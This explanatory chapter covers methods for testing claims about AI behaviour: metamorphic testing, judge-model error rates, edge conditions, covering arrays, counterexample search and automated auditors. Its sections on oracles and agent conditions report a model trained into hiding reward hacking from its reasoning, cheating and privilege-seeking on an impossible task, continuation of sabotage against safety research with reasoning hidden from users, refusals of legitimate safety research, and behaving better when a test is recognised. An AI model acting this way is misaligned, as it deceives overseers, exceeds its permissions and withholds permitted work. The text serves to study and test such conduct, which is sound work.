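In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. The judge marked 10.8% of all answers wrong when the raters thought them correct, and made the opposite mistake in only 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62% with the judge and 72% with the raters. The judge apparently rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts because they were not specific enough. More than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong were correct according to the raters, so counting each of them as a violation would be a serious error.

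### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The computer scientists T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing with such rules in 1998. If *f* is the system and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two inputs, the rule has the form:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

In words, whenever the inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs should satisfy the relation *R*ₒ. For example, if *x*₂ = −*x*₁, the squares of the two numbers should be equal. A program that gives 49 for the square of 7 and 48 for the square of −7 must contain an error, and the tester can know this without knowing which answer is right. However, a program that returned 0 for every input would pass this test.

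For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 such relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 and tried them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two things in a text. In one test, GPT-4 first answered that a sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it. After a paraphrase that should have made no difference, it answered that the sentence did follow.

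Across 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates for single relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They had picked about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

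Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit was supposed to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer was little evidence of a fault in the model. Other false alarms came from the software that scored how similar two answers were in meaning. It sometimes scored two replies as different when both meant "unknown", and it could treat "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when either would describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. These errors did not occur in the task with only three permitted answers, which is a good reason to ask for an answer from a fixed list where the claim allows it.

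Repeating a failed test does little to separate real faults from false alarms. When Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each, 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of real faults recurred in every run. So did 46% of false alarms caused by faulty edits, since rerunning a test doesn't correct the edit.

The relations also missed most wrong answers. According to the datasets' answer keys, the model answered the original input incorrectly in roughly 37% of tests. The relation still held in nearly three-quarters of these, often because the model made a similar mistake on the edited input. Metamorphic tests are therefore good at showing inconsistency, but passing one is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Their great advantage is low cost, since one relation can serve as the oracle for millions of unlabelled inputs.

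The result can depend heavily on the quality of the edits. In a newer study, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news stories and software problem reports. Their method hides one word at a time to find the word that most affects the model's decision, then has a language model rewrite the text around it. Two automatic checks discard edits that change the meaning or read unnaturally. When the researchers simply deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model appeared to fail in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after the checks.

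The guided method found 2.30 times as many verified failures as cruder edits. Most of the gain seems to come from the language model's more natural rewriting. When the model weakened or removed a word, choosing that word by its influence led to failures 4.63% of the time, compared with 3.91% for a random word. When the model inserted a misleading word, choosing by influence made no reliable difference.

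The checks are sometimes wrong too. Human raters agreed that 94.7% of the edits that passed the meaning check had kept the correct label, but they also judged that 66 of the 108 rejected edits had kept it, so some discarded failures may have been real. One of the paper's own examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and would pass both checks, although a model could reasonably stop calling the edited review positive.

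For the coding agent, one relation might be that renaming the project folder should not change which files the agent deletes. Another might be that the agent keeps the logs when the user's reply changes from "yes, delete the logs" to "no, keep the logs". An agent that deleted the user's notes under both folder names would still satisfy the first relation, so these relations can supplement the comparison with the consent log but not replace it.

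### Judge models and rare violations

When no program can apply the definition and there is no reference answer, testers often use a judge model. It can read free text, follow a written definition and label thousands of outputs in an hour. But it also makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a small error rate can make the result unreliable.

Suppose a judge model reads 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are violations, and it catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the clean outputs.

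| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are real violations. A tester who counted every flag as a violation would report a violation rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. The judge classifies about 95% of the outputs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly. If 20% of the outputs were violations, 82% of the same judge's flags would be real.

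Real judges show the same effect. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a hate-speech judge model on an older collection of outputs and on 900 new ones. The judge caught 92% of the hateful outputs both times, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 82% to 79%. The share fell because hateful outputs were rarer in the new sample, at 26% instead of 47%. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged only 9% of the clean outputs in the new sample, compared with about 18% in the old collection. If hateful outputs made up 1% of a sample and the judge's error rates were the same as in the new one, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

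*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI judge, an old Claude 3.5 model, with a human annotator on 855 replies from agents that remember earlier tasks. The judge missed only 2 of 177 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. It also caught all 81 replies in which the annotator found that the agent's memory had caused the harm, but it flagged 161 in total, about twice the annotator's count.

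A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct the total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of how often a system fails, and can let them differ between kinds of output. In its simplest form, such a correction is:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. But if the tester believed that the false-alarm rate was 4%, the estimate would be 2.2%. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes a lot of labelling, because even ten false alarms among 200 clean outputs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%.

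When violations are rare, it is usually better to have people read every flagged output. Moshood and colleagues did this with their 312 flagged replies and upheld only 19 of the flags. But reading flagged outputs doesn't find the violations that the judge missed. In the invented example, the 9,415 unflagged outputs include 10 violations, and someone who read 500 of those outputs at random would have a 58% chance of finding no violations.

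Some errors also favour one system over another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that judge models may favour an answer because of its position in a list or its length, and that they tend to mark leniently. If a new version of a chatbot writes longer replies, a judge that favours longer answers may rate it higher even if nothing else has changed. Not all judges are lenient, as the strict legal judge shows, so a tester has to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on the task at hand.

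Comparing several LLM judges can be an easy way to detect possible problems when no human labels exist. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six safety criteria instead of a single choice between safe and unsafe, and also checks each judge's self-consistency. It reports that the pattern of disagreement varies with the criterion and the type of harm. Disagreement means that at least one judge is wrong or the criterion is unclear, but judges that agree may still share a mistake.

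### When people decide

Researchers usually check judges against human raters, and for a word like "consent" there is no higher authority. But human raters are slow and expensive, and how well they agree depends heavily on the question. The two raters in *Beyond Case Law*, who could see the official answer, reached a kappa of 0.88. Chen and Besenk asked online workers to judge whether an edit kept a text's label and read naturally. Those workers reached only 0.50, even after the researchers discarded 8 of 92 submissions for failing an attention check.

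Low agreement may come from careless raters or from a definition that leaves cases open. A definition of "consent", for example, might not specify whether the instruction "clean up this project" counts. In that case, amending the definition and relabelling the affected cases would be better than adding a third rater, which would produce a majority without making the question any clearer.

### An oracle that tracks the wrong thing

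An oracle can also accurately detect something other than the violation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

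During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who used the hacking-related words as the oracle would have reported a large improvement.

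This was one small run, separate from any production model, and the signs of hacking in the solutions are an imperfect oracle. But in a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it.

The reasoning could still help a tester find hacks, since the model mentioned most of them even at the end of training. But counting those mentions was a poor way to count hacks, because training had changed how often the model mentioned them. A tester of the coding agent would have the same problem if they searched its messages for "deleted". If an update made the agent write less, the count could fall even if the agent deleted as many files as before. Comparing fingerprints would still show that the files were missing.

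## Choosing edge conditions and boundary cases

Once testers can recognise a violation, they need to choose which situations to run the system in. If the invented coding agent deletes files only when the system's bin is unavailable, a thousand runs with a working bin won't show this behaviour. A bin failure is an edge condition, a circumstance at or beyond the limits of what the claim's author considered or the usual tests cover. A boundary case is a test case just to one side of a line where the correct behaviour changes, such as a file that the user's permission only just covers.

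### Turning hidden assumptions into conditions

Testers can look for hidden assumptions in a test that the system has already passed. They list the conditions of that run that the claim doesn't mention, then ask which could be different in real use. For example, the coding agent might have passed in a short conversation, with clear instructions and tools that all worked. The claim covers every run within its scope, so it should hold without any of these conditions.

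| Hidden assumption | A condition that tests it |
|---|---|
| The tools work. | The command that moves files to the bin returns an error. |
| The task is possible. | The user asks the agent to free 10 GB in a project that takes up 2 GB. |
| The instructions agree. | The system prompt requires permission for every deletion, but a note in the project tells agents to remove unused files at once. |
| The agent has the permissions it needs. | The folder that it has to tidy is read-only. |
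| The conversation is short. | The user said which files to keep 200 messages ago. |
| The agent has behaved well so far. | The history shows the agent deleting a file without asking. |

Each edge condition needs a normal version for comparison, with everything else unchanged. If an agent deletes a file when the recycle bin is unavailable, it might have deleted the same file even if the bin had been available.

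In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They built 11 simulated settings and varied 12 conditions in them, such as whether people were monitoring the agent and the scenario's date. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (April 2026), they ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models, switching the conditions at random. Random switching works well for estimating each condition's average effect, but a tester who wants to find a failure in a few dozen runs has to choose the cases more carefully.

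### Input classes and boundary values

Software testers group possible inputs into classes, where the system should treat all inputs in a class the same way, and test at least one input from each class. Suppose a customer-service agent may approve refunds of up to and including $500 but must send larger ones to a manager. Positive amounts up to $500 form one class, and larger amounts form another. Zero, negative amounts, amounts in another currency and requests that mention no amount each need their own class.

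Errors often occur where two classes meet, so the tester adds refunds of $499, $500 and $501. If a programmer wrote "less than 500" instead of "at most 500", the program will go wrong only at $500, and testing $100 and $900 would not reveal the mistake. Looking for boundaries can also expose gaps in the rule. For example, two $300 refunds on the same order exceed the limit only if it applies to the whole order rather than to each refund.

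The file-deletion claim has boundaries too. Under the earlier definition, a changed file counts as deleted if fewer than half of its old lines survive, so a ten-line file should be tested with four, five and six surviving lines. It counts as deleted only when four survive. If the user agrees to the removal of a folder called "logs", the agent may delete a file inside it but not one in a neighbouring folder called "logs-old". A shortcut inside "logs" that leads to another folder is a harder case. The agent may remove the shortcut, but it may not follow it and delete files in the other folder, because the user never agreed to that.

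Testing one input from each class works only if the system treats the whole class alike, and language models often don't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 136 groups of four easy questions, each group made up of slight variations on the same question, and ran each question six times. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the groups where the model failed at all, it failed only one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a group would miss the problem three times out of four. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Testing a language model on several inputs from each class, and running each input several times, is therefore safer.

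### Covering every pair of conditions

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. The coding agent might handle a missing bin or a request to tidy up on its own, but delete files when it faces both. Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Four conditions with three settings each have 81 combinations, but the nine runs below include every pair of settings from any two conditions.

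| Run | Request | User's word on deletion | Tools | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a feature | None | All work | New conversation |
| 2 | Add a feature | Delete only the logs | Bin unavailable | Long |
| 3 | Add a feature | Delete nothing | Commands time out | Earlier deletion without asking |
| 4 | Tidy the project | None | Bin unavailable | Earlier deletion without asking |
| 5 | Tidy the project | Delete only the logs | Commands time out | New conversation |
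| 6 | Tidy the project | Delete nothing | All work | Long |
| 7 | Free disk space | None | Commands time out | Long |
| 8 | Free disk space | Delete only the logs | All work | Earlier deletion without asking |
| 9 | Free disk space | Delete nothing | Bin unavailable | New conversation |

Readers can check this by choosing any two columns and finding a particular pair of settings. For example, "tidy the project" appears with "bin unavailable" in run 4, and "delete nothing" appears with a long history in run 6. The four columns form six pairs of columns, each with nine pairs of settings, which makes 54 pairs of settings in total. Each run covers six of these and none repeats, so the nine runs cover all 54. Fewer runs could not work, because any two columns have nine pairs of settings and each run covers only one of them.

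A pairwise covering array is a table of test cases that includes every combination of values for each pair of conditions at least once. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method relies on the assumption that most failures involve only a few conditions.

Each row also needs repeating because a language model's outputs vary. If a pair of conditions leads to a deletion in 20% of runs, running its row once will miss the problem 80% of the time, but 20 runs will miss it only about 1% of the time. Repeating the nine rows 20 times takes 180 runs, compared with 1,620 for all 81 combinations.

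### Failures that pairwise coverage misses

The nine runs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the agent deletes files only when the user asks for disk space, the user has said nothing about deletion, and the bin is unavailable. Runs 4, 7 and 9 each include two of these conditions, but no run includes all three. The four columns allow 108 combinations of three settings, and the table covers 36 of them, so it would miss two-thirds of three-condition failures if all were equally likely. Under the same assumption, it would miss eight-ninths of failures that need a particular setting in every column. It would also miss any failure that depends on something outside the table, such as the shortcut in the logs folder.

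Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how much such an array missed in tests of models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they altered the picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change came in four strengths, and they ran all 400 resulting combinations for every question. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question had a few garbled letters, but "brown" when both changes were made together.

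Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL got right when each change was applied alone, it got 29% wrong under at least one combination of changes. For Qwen3-VL the figure was 26%. The table shows how many of these vulnerable questions a tester would have found by trying 25 combinations per question, depending on how the tester chose the combinations.

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Found for Qwen2.5-VL | Found for Qwen3-VL |
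|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise array did only moderately better than chance. It treated the type and strength of each change as four separate conditions, so a failure that needed a particular blur and a particular amount of garbling could depend on all four rather than just two. Testing only the extremes also missed failures. Among the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed under a milder one.

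These are small open models answering questions about pictures, so the percentages may be quite different for a coding agent. But the last row suggests an easy improvement that should work more widely, which is to add the combinations that have caused trouble for earlier versions or similar systems.

### Small changes to questions

Requests in ordinary language don't fall on a number line where testers can look for a boundary, so researchers developed other ways to generate revealing cases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that uses three types of test, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tried it on programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including a commercial one from Google.

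| Type of test | Example | Failure rate of Google's program | A version for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative. | 90.4% | When the user asks for one new comment, every file survives. |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing one place name with another should not change the verdict. | 20.8% | Typing errors in a request should not change which files survive. |
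| Directional: a change whose effect should go a known way | Adding "You are lame" should not make the verdict more positive. | 34.6% | Calling a file the only copy should not make the agent readier to delete it. |

The second and third types are metamorphic relations. The results are out of date, since Google's program is from 2019, but researchers still use the method. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's changes for large language models. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) applied an invariance test to models that write mathematical proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small open model, proved 58.9% of the original statements at the first attempt, but only 56.0% when researchers rewrote them without changing their meaning.

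Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, are closer to boundary values. An expert edits a test question slightly so that the correct answer changes, and the tester checks whether the model gets both versions right. For the coding agent, a pair might be "delete everything in logs, including errors.txt" and "delete everything in logs, except errors.txt". An agent that ignores the last part of the sentence will treat errors.txt the same way both times, so it will pass one test and fail the other.

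A third approach is to regenerate the whole question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to some problems, which lowered performance by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers hypothesised that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

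The evidence from the new names and numbers was weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study with 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent, they found a statistically significant change in performance for only 8 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the result in four of those models. Harder arithmetic could explain some of what had looked like a failure of reasoning. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the padded problems.

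A tester who regenerates questions should check that the new ones aren't unintentionally harder. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this for logic puzzles by varying the statements needed for the answer separately from the irrelevant ones. This makes it possible to distinguish a model that struggles with long reasoning from one that is easily distracted.

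Current models handle small changes to easy questions much better than earlier ones did, but they still make mistakes. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, and the fifth-best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 80.5%. Errors in perceiving pictures accounted for about 73% of wrong answers. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

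These scores probably understate how well the models do on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Human volunteers without tools got only 91% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed those that people found hard.

### Conditions that matter for agents

An agent acts over many steps, so its circumstances can matter as much as the wording of the request. **Failing tools** and **impossible tasks** often go together, because a fault can remove the only legitimate way to finish. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. This one case doesn't show that the impossibility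 caused the cheating, especially since every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. A better test would compare solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task. Impossible tasks also simplify the test oracle, because an agent that reports success must be wrong or have used a forbidden shortcut.

**Missing permissions** can create a similar temptation. In the same analysis, a common form of cheating was trying to gain extra privileges on systems outside the task. If the coding agent has to tidy a read-only folder, the tester should therefore check not only whether the files survived but also whether the agent reported the restriction or tried to remove it.

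The closest evidence on **conflicting instructions** comes from AISI's study of 12 conditions. AISI reports that suggesting the people in a scenario had different aims from the agent changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, and that giving the agent an explicit goal had an effect of about the same size. Telling it not to do things that people would disapprove of also had a large effect. An agent's behaviour under clear, consistent instructions may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour when instructions conflict. Before testing conflicting instructions, the tester has to decide which one should take priority. Under the file-deletion claim, only a message from the user counts as consent, so the note telling agents to remove unused files does not authorise deletion.

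**Long histories** give an agent more chances to change course. In one set of simulations in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the model received an automatic message to carry on whenever it stopped before reporting the task complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused a task at first, then began it after two or three such messages. A test that ended at the first refusal would have recorded only the refusal. The coding agent needs a similar test, where it asks permission to delete a file and receives only an automatic "continue". The annotator in *Remembering More, Risking More* found that memory of earlier tasks can also lead to harm.

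Finally, the history may contain **earlier misconduct**, by the agent itself or by another agent whose work it has taken over. AISI has tested this case directly.

### AISI's sabotage evaluations

AISI wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In the first round, Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four factors:

- the purpose of the research, which could be safety-related, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or general, such as improving its mathematics
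- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

Another model played the user and simulated the results of the tested model's actions. The tested models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A judge model flagged a few cases as sabotage, but people who read a selection of them found only false alarms.

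Varying the factors separately revealed a different problem. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and the purpose of the research had the most effect on whether they refused. The overall refusal rate was the same whether or not the research would change the model being tested. Some results were also distorted because the model playing the user had been instructed to look for misbehaviour, so it sometimes turned a harmless task into a worrying one. For example, it changed a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught models to do pupils' homework for them. The researchers therefore added scenarios without that instruction. A tester who makes a situation unusual in one respect should check that it hasn't become unusual in others.

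The second round, in AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), had 297 scenarios, and the models always worked alone. AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also hardly ever refused to help.

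AISI then added cases in which misconduct had already begun. A separate model generated realistic histories of an assistant starting to sabotage the research, and AISI cut these off at various points. The tested model took over from there and could either correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Actively continued sabotage already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
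| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

For three of the four models, these results refute the claim that the model never takes part in sabotage, but not the narrower claim that it never starts any. The histories were artificial, and a model may never face one like them. AISI accepts that this makes the evidence less direct, but points out that where several models work on the same research, one could inherit another's unfinished work. It also says that nobody yet knows whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it in some untested situation.

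The continuation test also affects the choice of oracle. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's written reasoning conflicted with what it presented to users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An oracle that read only the messages to users could have missed much of the sabotage.

The absence of unprompted sabotage is encouraging but limited evidence. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. A clean result in one kind of scenario is also weak evidence about other scenarios or newer models. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains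 in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A tester can use the continuation method on the coding agent by starting some runs from a history in which an agent has already deleted one of the user's files without asking. The script should take its fingerprints when the tested agent takes over, so that only later deletions count against that agent.

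## Searching for counterexamples

In a search for counterexamples, testers use each result to help decide what to try next, rather than running through a fixed list of edge conditions. If the hypothetical coding agent overwrites nearly half of a file when disk space is short, they try a fuller disk or a longer file. Because they look for conditions that are likely to cause failures, the share of runs that fail doesn't estimate the violation rate.

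### Random cases, mutation and guided search

Much of the theory comes from engineers who test cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. In a method they call falsification, they state a requirement precisely, then search in simulation for conditions that make the system break it.

Suppose the claim is that an imaginary self-driving car always stays more than 5 metres from the car ahead. A tester simulates both cars travelling at the same speed until the one in front brakes to a stop. The self-driving car brakes just as hard but one second later, so at 20 metres per second it ends up 20 metres closer than it started. The tester doesn't know about the delay, but can choose any speed from 10 to 30 metres per second and any starting gap from 30 to 60 metres.

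**Random generation** picks both numbers by chance. The car comes too close in only about 2% of the possible combinations, those with a high speed and a small gap, so 20 random runs have a 66% chance of finding no failure. Random cases are a good start because they are easy to generate and don't depend on the tester's ideas about what might go wrong, but a passing run doesn't help the tester decide where to look next.

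**Mutation** starts from a known case and changes it a little. Suppose an earlier version of the car failed at 28 metres per second with a gap of 36 metres. The new version passes that test but fails about 14% of the cases where the speed is within 2 metres per second of the original and the gap is within 4 metres. For a coding agent, the starting cases could be users' complaints or tests that earlier versions failed.

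**Guided search** also uses a score for how close the system came to failing. Here the score is the smallest value of the distance minus 5 during the run:

score = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 5)

where *d*(*t*) is the distance in metres at time *t*. If the distances are 12, 8 and 5.6 metres, the score is 0.6. A negative score is a counterexample, and so is a score of exactly zero, because the claim says "more than". A search might go like this:

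| Run | Speed (m/s) | Starting gap (m) | Smallest distance (m) | Score | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 20 | Raises the speed |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 15 | Keeps the new speed and widens the gap |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 20 | Goes back to run 2 and narrows the gap |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 13 | 8 | Keeps the new gap and raises the speed |
| 5 | 29 | 38 | 9 | 4 | Keeps the new speed and narrows the gap |
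| 6 | 29 | 33 | 4 | −1 | Reports a counterexample |

The first five runs all pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures could not have told them apart.

In 2009, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas showed how to compute such a score for requirements in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. When two requirements are combined, the overall score is the lower of their scores if both must hold and the higher if either is enough. The tester has to put the scores on comparable scales first, since margins of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees may not be equally worrying.

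A guided search can also get stuck. If the car had an unrelated fault that appeared only at 11 metres per second, every step in the table would lead away from it. Truong Nghiem, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010) used random steps and sometimes accepted a worse score, which helps a search escape dead ends. A search can also keep the best case of each of many kinds, rather than only the best overall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses this approach to find situations that defeat game-playing agents. MADRID is fast because it doesn't train an attacker.

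The file-deletion claim is harder to score because most files are either there or gone, though overwriting can leave part of a file. Since the earlier definition sets the limit at half of a file's old lines, the score can be the smallest surviving share among the user's files, minus one half. A run that leaves 55% of the old lines in the user's notes scores 0.05. One that leaves 40% scores −0.1 and is a counterexample, unless the user asked for a rewrite.

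For outright deletion, the tester might score the steps that lead up to it, such as drafting a deletion command. A careless choice of steps would mislead the search. For example, if talking about deletion raised the score, the search would collect runs in which the agent asks the user for permission, as it should. The agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so the tester should average each case's score over several runs. Otherwise a chance result may send the search in the wrong direction.

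### Shrinking a failing case

The first counterexample a search finds often contains details irrelevant to the failure. Shrinking removes parts of the case and keeps each removal if the failure persists. QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000, generates random inputs for a program, and its later versions shrink any input that fails. If a sorting program mishandles a list of 30 numbers, the tool tries shorter lists and smaller numbers, and may find a list of two that still causes the failure.

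Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, removes pieces of a failing input, starting with large pieces and moving to smaller ones. In one case, it reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to one. The method stops when removing any one remaining piece makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing case may still exist, but reaching it could require removing two pieces at once.

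When a tester simplifies a failing case by removing one detail at a time, running each version once is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the coding agent deletes a file in 30% of runs of the original case. If the tester removes an irrelevant detail and runs the case once, there is a 70% chance that the agent deletes nothing, which would make the detail look essential. Twenty runs would almost certainly include a deletion. But if removing an important detail cut the rate to 3%, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one deletion in 20 runs, and the tester might discard the detail. If the tester discards a detail only when the agent deletes a file in at least three of 20 runs, the chance of keeping the irrelevant detail is about 4%, and the chance of discarding the important one is about 2%.

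In this invented example, the original case has 150 earlier messages, a project of 60 files, a note that agents should remove unused files, a warning that the disk is nearly full, a bin that doesn't work, and a request to "make room for the new build".

| What the tester removes | Runs with a deletion, out of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | Start shrinking |
| The 150 earlier messages | 6 | Leave them out |
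| The note and the disk warning | 0 | Put both back |
| The note alone | 8 | Leave it out |
| 56 of the 60 files | 5 | Leave them out |
| The bin failure | 1 | Put it back |

Removing the warning alone doesn't need testing because the note is already gone, so the test would repeat the third row. The shrunk case has four files, a disk warning, a broken bin and the request, and is much easier for a developer to investigate than the original.

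In the last row, the agent deleted a file although the bin was working. This single deletion is too little evidence to justify leaving out the bin failure, but it is still a counterexample. If a developer fixed only how the agent responds to a broken bin, the agent would still violate the claim.

Shrinking can also change what counts as a violation. If the user's message is "delete everything in logs, except errors.txt", removing the last two words gives the agent permission to delete errors.txt. The file still disappears, so a script that checks only for missing files would report the same failure. The tester has to update the consent log after every change to the user's messages.

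### Automated auditors

Many claims about chatbots have no obvious score for how close a test came to a counterexample. A tester can instead use an automated auditor, a language model that probes another model and bases each new message on the replies so far. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the agent deletes files when it runs out of space". The auditor generates a scenario, exchanges messages with the tested model over many turns and supplies simulated results for its tools. According to the overview *Petri*, the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently from there. A separate judge model scores the finished transcript.

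Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions, and found cases of models being deceptive, subverting oversight and cooperating with misuse. It has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and measures to make models less likely to suspect they are being tested, including a classifier that flags implausible actions by the auditor.

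Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026 and lets researchers adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, at the same time. The handover matters because a developer that writes its own auditing tool has some control over what the audit tests for.

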